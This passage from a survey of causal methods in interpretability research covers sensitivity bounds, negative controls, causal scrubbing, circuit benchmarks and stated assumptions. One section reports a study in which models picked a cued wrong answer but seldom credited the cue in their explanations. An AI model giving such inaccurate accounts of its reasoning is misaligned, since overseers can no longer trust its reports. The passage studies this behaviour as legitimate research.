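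Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, use a more general bound. They estimate how a language model will perform on a new kind of text, where performance may depend on variables that its representation of the text leaves out. The error from these variables is at most

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The researcher has to choose plausible values for C_Y, C_D and ρ. C_Y and C_D measure how strongly the omitted variables relate to the outcome and to the difference between the two kinds of text, and ρ measures how far those two relationships coincide. The data determine σ, the typical error in predicting the outcome, and ν, which grows as overlap gets worse.

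Lin and colleagues do not study circuits, but if researchers applied the bound to the slope of an output on a component's activation, the last term, ν, would be 1 divided by the standard deviation that remains in the activation after adjustment. If adjustment leaves 1 per cent of the original variance, ν is ten times as large as it was before. If adjustment leaves none, the bound is infinite. Sensitivity analysis therefore can't make up for an adjustment that removes nearly all the variation in the cause.

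Researchers can also bound the effect when an instrument is imperfect. In the example where the estimate was 2.5, suppose they are confident that one unit of Z changes Y by no more than 1 in either direction through routes other than A. The true effect is then between 1.5 and 3.5. If the instrument had moved A by only 0.1 per unit, the range would extend 10 on either side of the estimate.

### Where these methods are worth using

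A researcher who can run the model and overwrite its activations should usually patch the component or compute a gradient, because both measure an effect directly. Adjustment has to infer the effect from variation that may not exist.

Instruments could still be useful in an open model if the researcher adds independent random noise to the outputs of many components at once. Each noise term enters through one component, so it has no separate route to the output, as a perturbation further upstream might. The researcher could then estimate the average effect of every component from the same set of runs by relating the output to the noise terms rather than to the noisy activations. Small amounts of noise would also keep activations near their natural values. A gradient gives similar information with less computation, so this design makes most sense when the output has no usable gradient, such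 as a human's grade of a sampled answer.

A researcher who can edit prompts and read activations, but can't set activations, can use randomised edits to measure how an edit affects a component and how it affects the output. Dividing the second effect by the first doesn't give the component's effect on the output, because the edit also affects the output through other routes. Still, if several different edits change a component's activation a lot and never change the output, the component probably matters little on those prompts, unless other routes cancel its effect each time.

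Without access to the model, a researcher who has only stored activations and outputs can draw weaker conclusions. The researcher can adjust for known properties of the prompts, such as topic or format, as long as each property occurs with a range of activations. A sensitivity analysis can then show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the remaining association between activations and outputs. This is a reasonable way to choose which components to test first once someone has access to the model.

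## Controls, known ground truth and stated assumptions

Researchers who can overwrite any activation can measure a patch's effect exactly, without instrumental variables or proxies. But if ablating a head halves a model's lead for the right answer, they still need controls to tell whether ablating a typical head would do as much damage, or whether the same ablation would hurt an unrelated task just as badly.

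### Effects that should be absent

A negative control is a test that should show little or no effect if the researcher's explanation is right. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. As a negative control for neural networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one with the same architecture but random weights. A probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights still did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A random network scrambles its input without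 erasing it, so a probe can still detect which words a review contains.

The comparison may need only 20 randomised networks. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint from early in training.

Beating a random network is still a weak test. Controls that leave the trained network intact are stricter. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* shows this with a copying task in which GPT-2 small reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The study used 100 examples to pick the five heads whose ablation did the most damage and another 100 to measure their effects. On the new examples, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029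 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers, and none of 1,000 sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

The heads therefore matter, but perhaps not specifically for copying. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to addition questions by about 0.27, two-thirds of the effect on copying. About 8 per cent of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference between the two tasks. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank and 27 per cent of random sets matched it. The study measured log-probability because GPT-2 small got every addition question wrong even before ablation, so accuracy couldn't fall. An unrelated task that the model can do would be a better control.

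Researchers can also use a candidate cause that failed a validity check as a control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes a direction linked to capitulation (giving in) from the residual stream of several models, and of another model where the direction had already failed such a check. If removing the rejected direction also changed behaviour, the procedure would be disturbing models in some general way.

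### A null with the variable's identity removed

Random directions are a weak control if the method for finding a direction tends to pick influential ones regardless of the variable being studied. A stricter control runs the same method on data from which the researcher has removed the variable of interest.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this control to study how models explain their own answers. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations attributed the answer to it in only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases. The models might still have used the cue when writing their explanations without mentioning it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed, changed which wrong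 option the cue named, and looked for three kinds of evidence inside the models:

| Evidence | Promising result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | 2.4 times as much as random components | The same comparison on other questions, with a required ratio of 2 | 1.85 |
| Patching activations from the answering step into the explaining step changes the output | A change of 0.194 | Activations from a prompt with a different cue | A change of 0.189 |
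| A direction predicts which option the cue named, and erasing it changes the output | 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue itself | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels | 61 to 76 per cent of that effect |

The figures in the last row come from Llama-3.2-3B, which had the largest effect of the three models. To find the direction, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the model's activations under one cue from its activations under the other and estimated how each option shifted them. The null came from the same calculation, but with the option labels randomly reassigned for each training question. An ordinary random direction with realistic statistics had a smaller effect than the cue direction in all three runs, so using only that control would have made the result look specific to the cue. The rule, fixed in advance, required the null to account for clearly less than half of the effect.

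The scrambled null may be too strict. Its direction is a weighted sum of the same real differences between cues, so it probably lies close to the directions that distinguish the options. Erasing it can therefore remove some information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish that explanations use the cue, which is the right conclusion from a failed test against a strict null.

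A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test when the researcher replaced the activation's component along the cue direction instead of erasing it. But these replacements changed the activation about three times as much as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as much as those along the random one. Edits along directions of equal length can differ in size, because the size depends on how much of the activation lies along each direction. Researchers should therefore report the size of the edits in the control as well as in the main experiment. Changing the option that the cue names also changes whether the cue agrees with the model's answer, so even passing against all of these nulls wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

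### Causal scrubbing

Most of these controls examine one component or direction at a time, while causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the method. A researcher writes the explanation as a small graph and assigns each node to a part of the network. The algorithm then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

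Suppose a network reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D reports whether either check succeeded. Component C and the third number are supposedly irrelevant. Scrubbing works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which D should report "true".
2. Pick another input for which D should also report "true", say (8, 0, 4). D's value will now stand for this input.
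3. Build that value from new parts. Since 8 is above 3, take A's output from a random input whose first number is above 3. Since 0 is not, take B's output from a random input whose second number is 3 or less. Take C's output from any input at all.
4. Treat the inputs to A and B in the same way. A, for example, receives a suitable first number but second and third numbers from a random input.
5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and compare the network's average performance with its normal performance.

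Redwood Research scored explanations on a scale where 100 per cent is the normal model's loss and 0 is its loss when the labels are shuffled. For a small transformer that judges whether parentheses balance, a broad explanation of three heads with a detailed account of two of them scored 88 per cent. Adding a detailed account of the third head lowered the score to 72 per cent. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simple textbook account scored 35 per cent. A revised account, in which the heads match three tokens instead of one and use some extra information, scored 86 per cent.

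These percentages can make an explanation look better than it is. The scrubbed parenthesis model scored 72 per cent but had an average loss of 1.22. A model that ignored its input and always predicted a 26 per cent chance of balance, the true proportion, would have had a loss of 0.57.

Geiger and colleagues point out that a low causal scrubbing score also doesn't show which part of the explanation is wrong, because the method intervenes on every connection in the network. One run of the parenthesis test combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

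A wrong explanation can get a high score because errors cancel in the average. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits without a component, and the component raises the lead to 4 on half the prompts and lowers it to 2 on the other half. To test an explanation in which the component is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces its output with one from a random prompt. The average lead is still 3, so the explanation gets a perfect score, although the lead changes by 2 on about half the prompts. Researchers can catch this by also reporting the average absolute change per prompt.

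Redwood Research describes other ways for a false explanation to pass. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. An explanation can also score too high if it leaves out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. To expose such omissions, the researchers suggest letting an adversary add detail to the explanation where it changes the score most.

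Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing. More recently, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reported that its circuits fell short of the method's standard. In early experiments, one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

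### Networks with known circuits

These tests can show how often a method finds the right circuit only if researchers already know that circuit. The compiler Tracr produces networks with known circuits, but their weights are unnatural and their components barely interact. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic networks, trained to follow a known algorithm. Training rewards a network if swapping activations inside the intended circuit changes its output as the algorithm predicts, and penalises any effect from components outside the circuit.

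Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined one network of this kind, trained on IOI, with ordinary language models whose circuits are unknown. In the trained network, they checked how well each method ranked the true circuit's edges above the others (AUROC). In GPT-2 small, they could only measure how closely circuits of many sizes reproduced the model's behaviour, with 0 as a perfect score. The table shows some of the results:

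| Method of scoring edges | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small on IOI, distance from the model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradients averaged over steps between the two activations (EAP-IG) | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching every edge gave the best circuits by the behavioural measure but did worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and because it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing several together. The reversal shows that a method's success on one network and measure may not carry over to another. It doesn't prove that the behavioural measure is misleading, because the two columns describe different networks.

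A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a variable that researchers expect a model to use, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In Gemma-2 2B, every method performed at about chance. Nobody knows whether the methods missed the variable or the model adds numbers in some other way.

Failure on a known circuit is a good reason to doubt a method, but success is weaker evidence in its favor, particularly on whether it can handle backups. The kind of training used in InterpBench suppresses the influence of everything outside the circuit, so it probably leaves few backups to find. Benchmarks that deliberately include a particular problem, as Liu and Chen's does with planted pathways, are better tests of how a method handles that problem.

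### Looking early and choosing tests along the way

Even a sound experiment can mislead if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple bound gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.05 either way after 738 tests. If the researcher checks the results after every hundred tests, each check adds a chance of error, and the overall risk rises above 5 per cent.

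*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the 5 per cent risk of error among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6/(π²n²). These shares add up to 1, so the researcher can stop at any point, but the intervals are wider. A second version, which narrows the intervals when scores vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in most of Asiaee's comparisons.

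Researchers also tend to look harder where they have found failures, which biases a simple average. Suppose a claim covers two kinds of intervention equally, and an explanation fails on 2 per cent of one kind and 40 per cent of the other. The true failure rate is 21 per cent. If the researcher makes 80 per cent of the tests on the second kind, the observed rate is 32.4 per cent. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by its intended probability divided by its actual one. The weights here are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the weighted rate is

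0.2 × 2.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 40 = 21 per cent.

Some tests must always follow the intended distribution, so that no weight becomes too large. Choosing the best of many candidates requires a separate correction. The simplest is to divide the permitted risk by the number of candidates. If the permitted risk is 5 per cent and the candidates are all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, each head gets 0.035 per cent.

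On the IOI task, Asiaee restored groups of heads in the corrupted run and measured how much of the clean behaviour returned. Certifying an average recovery of at least 90 per cent took 110 tests for the three name movers and 102 for a circuit of 13 heads. Both certificates are valid, but they leave the mechanism largely undetermined, because the restored heads already carry the results of earlier components.

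A certificate also applies only to the score and interventions that the researcher chose. Asiaee limits recovery on each prompt to between 0 and 100 per cent, so a patch that recovers 150 per cent on one prompt and 50 on another averages 75 per cent instead of 100. In a test on an image classifier, one compressed model matched the original's prediction 99 per cent of the time when each retained unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Asiaee says the method deals with estimation and leaves identification open, so certifying one explanation doesn't rule out another that fits equally well. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and adding more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

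### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu propose that interpretability researchers adopt a habit from econometrics, where authors say what has to be true for their data to support a causal conclusion. They ask authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the identification strategy, such as activation patching
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
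- give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible contrary finding for each core assumption
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

For the IOI circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route by which the model does the task, that patching doesn't switch on other routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest.

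Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show that authors rarely state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. By Lin and Liu's criteria, none had a full falsifiability test and three had a partial one. Five treated a good validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and another three did so in part.

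The audit covers ten deliberately chosen papers, and only one person coded them, so the counts can't show how common these omissions are. Some of the coding is also debatable. The coder found no falsifiability test in the IOI paper, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make their circuit and the full model perform differently, and they found and reported a large gap.

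A larger audit, in which two coders assessed 30 papers, again found no dedicated sections. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have known what sections the papers contained. They agreed on how much each paper disclosed in 57 per cent of cases, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.26. The number of papers that substituted a validation score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. The ten-paper audit is therefore better evidence that dedicated sections are missing.

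One objection is that stating an assumption doesn't test it. Lin and Liu want authors to stress-test at least one assumption, but their detailed rules only require describing a finding that would count against it, so an author could comply without running a new experiment. They do ask reviewers to watch for empty boilerplate. The record in econometrics isn't entirely reassuring either. In Locher and colleagues' review of studies that used instrumental variables, most of those that estimated an effect among compliers still described it as something else.

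Disclosing assumptions is still worthwhile, because readers can't check an assumption they don't know about. But disclosure should count for less here than in economics. An economist usually can't test whether an instrument affects the outcome by another route, so stating the assumption openly may be the best option. A researcher with full access to a network can ablate a suspected backup or change the replacement value within hours. For most assumptions about circuits, disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for testing.

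### Matching tests to threats

This table pairs the main threats to a patching result with tests for them:

| Threat | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The component only relays a result | Look for earlier locations where one patch has the same effect | An earlier location already holds the result |
| The two prompts differ in several ways | Change one property at a time | The effect follows a different property |
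| The effect depends on the rest of the network | Compare noising with denoising | The two differ widely, but the claim gives one size for both |
| A backup replaces the component | Ablate components jointly, using CoAx to find candidates | A supposedly essential component turns out to be replaceable, or a supposedly idle one matters once its backup is gone |
| The replacement value produces the effect | Repeat with averages, random prompts and matched prompts | The effect changes sign or disappears |
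| The patch works through an inactive pathway | Keep later neurons in their natural ranges, as in Hidden-Pathway Contribution | Most of the effect disappears |
| Similar interventions would do the same | Use matched random components, an unrelated task and a null with scrambled labels | The controls reproduce much of the effect |
| The result came from searching or stopping early | Use new prompts and correct for repeated looks and multiple candidates | The effect shrinks to the level of the controls |
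| Another explanation fits equally well | Find an intervention on which the two disagree | The rival predicts the outcome better |
| An unrecorded cause explains a correlation that nobody can test by intervening | Run a sensitivity analysis | A weak hidden cause would be enough |

Several results support the claim that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the indirect object's name to the output. Restoring this head in the corrupted run helps more than twice as much as restoring any other head, and its weights favour copying names. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the names and found a recovery score of 1.02 for the head, and 0.96 after rewording the prompts. Sparse autoencoder features for particular names failed the rewording test because, although they stayed active, ablating them had much less effect.

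Other tests narrow the claim. The S-inhibition heads steer head 9.9 away from the repeated name, so head 9.9 copies a name that earlier heads helped to select, rather than determining by itself which name is the indirect object. Its effect is much smaller under noising than under denoising, so the size of its contribution depends on the rest of the network. It also isn't essential, because removing all three name movers barely lowers the logit difference.

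An inactive pathway is an unlikely explanation, since the patch replaces the whole head with a value that occurs on a real prompt. Liu and Chen's check of IOI found few signs of the problem for whole-activation patches, though they patched the residual stream instead of this head. The effect of the replacement value is less clear, because the studies that used different values also measured different effects. An experiment could settle this by ablating head 9.9 alone, first with an average and then with values from single prompts, and measuring the same effect each time.

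The evidence therefore supports the more limited claim that, on IOI prompts, head 9.9 copies the name it attends to, and that restoring its output in a run with different names strongly favours the right answer. But GPT-2 small can do the task almost as well without this head.
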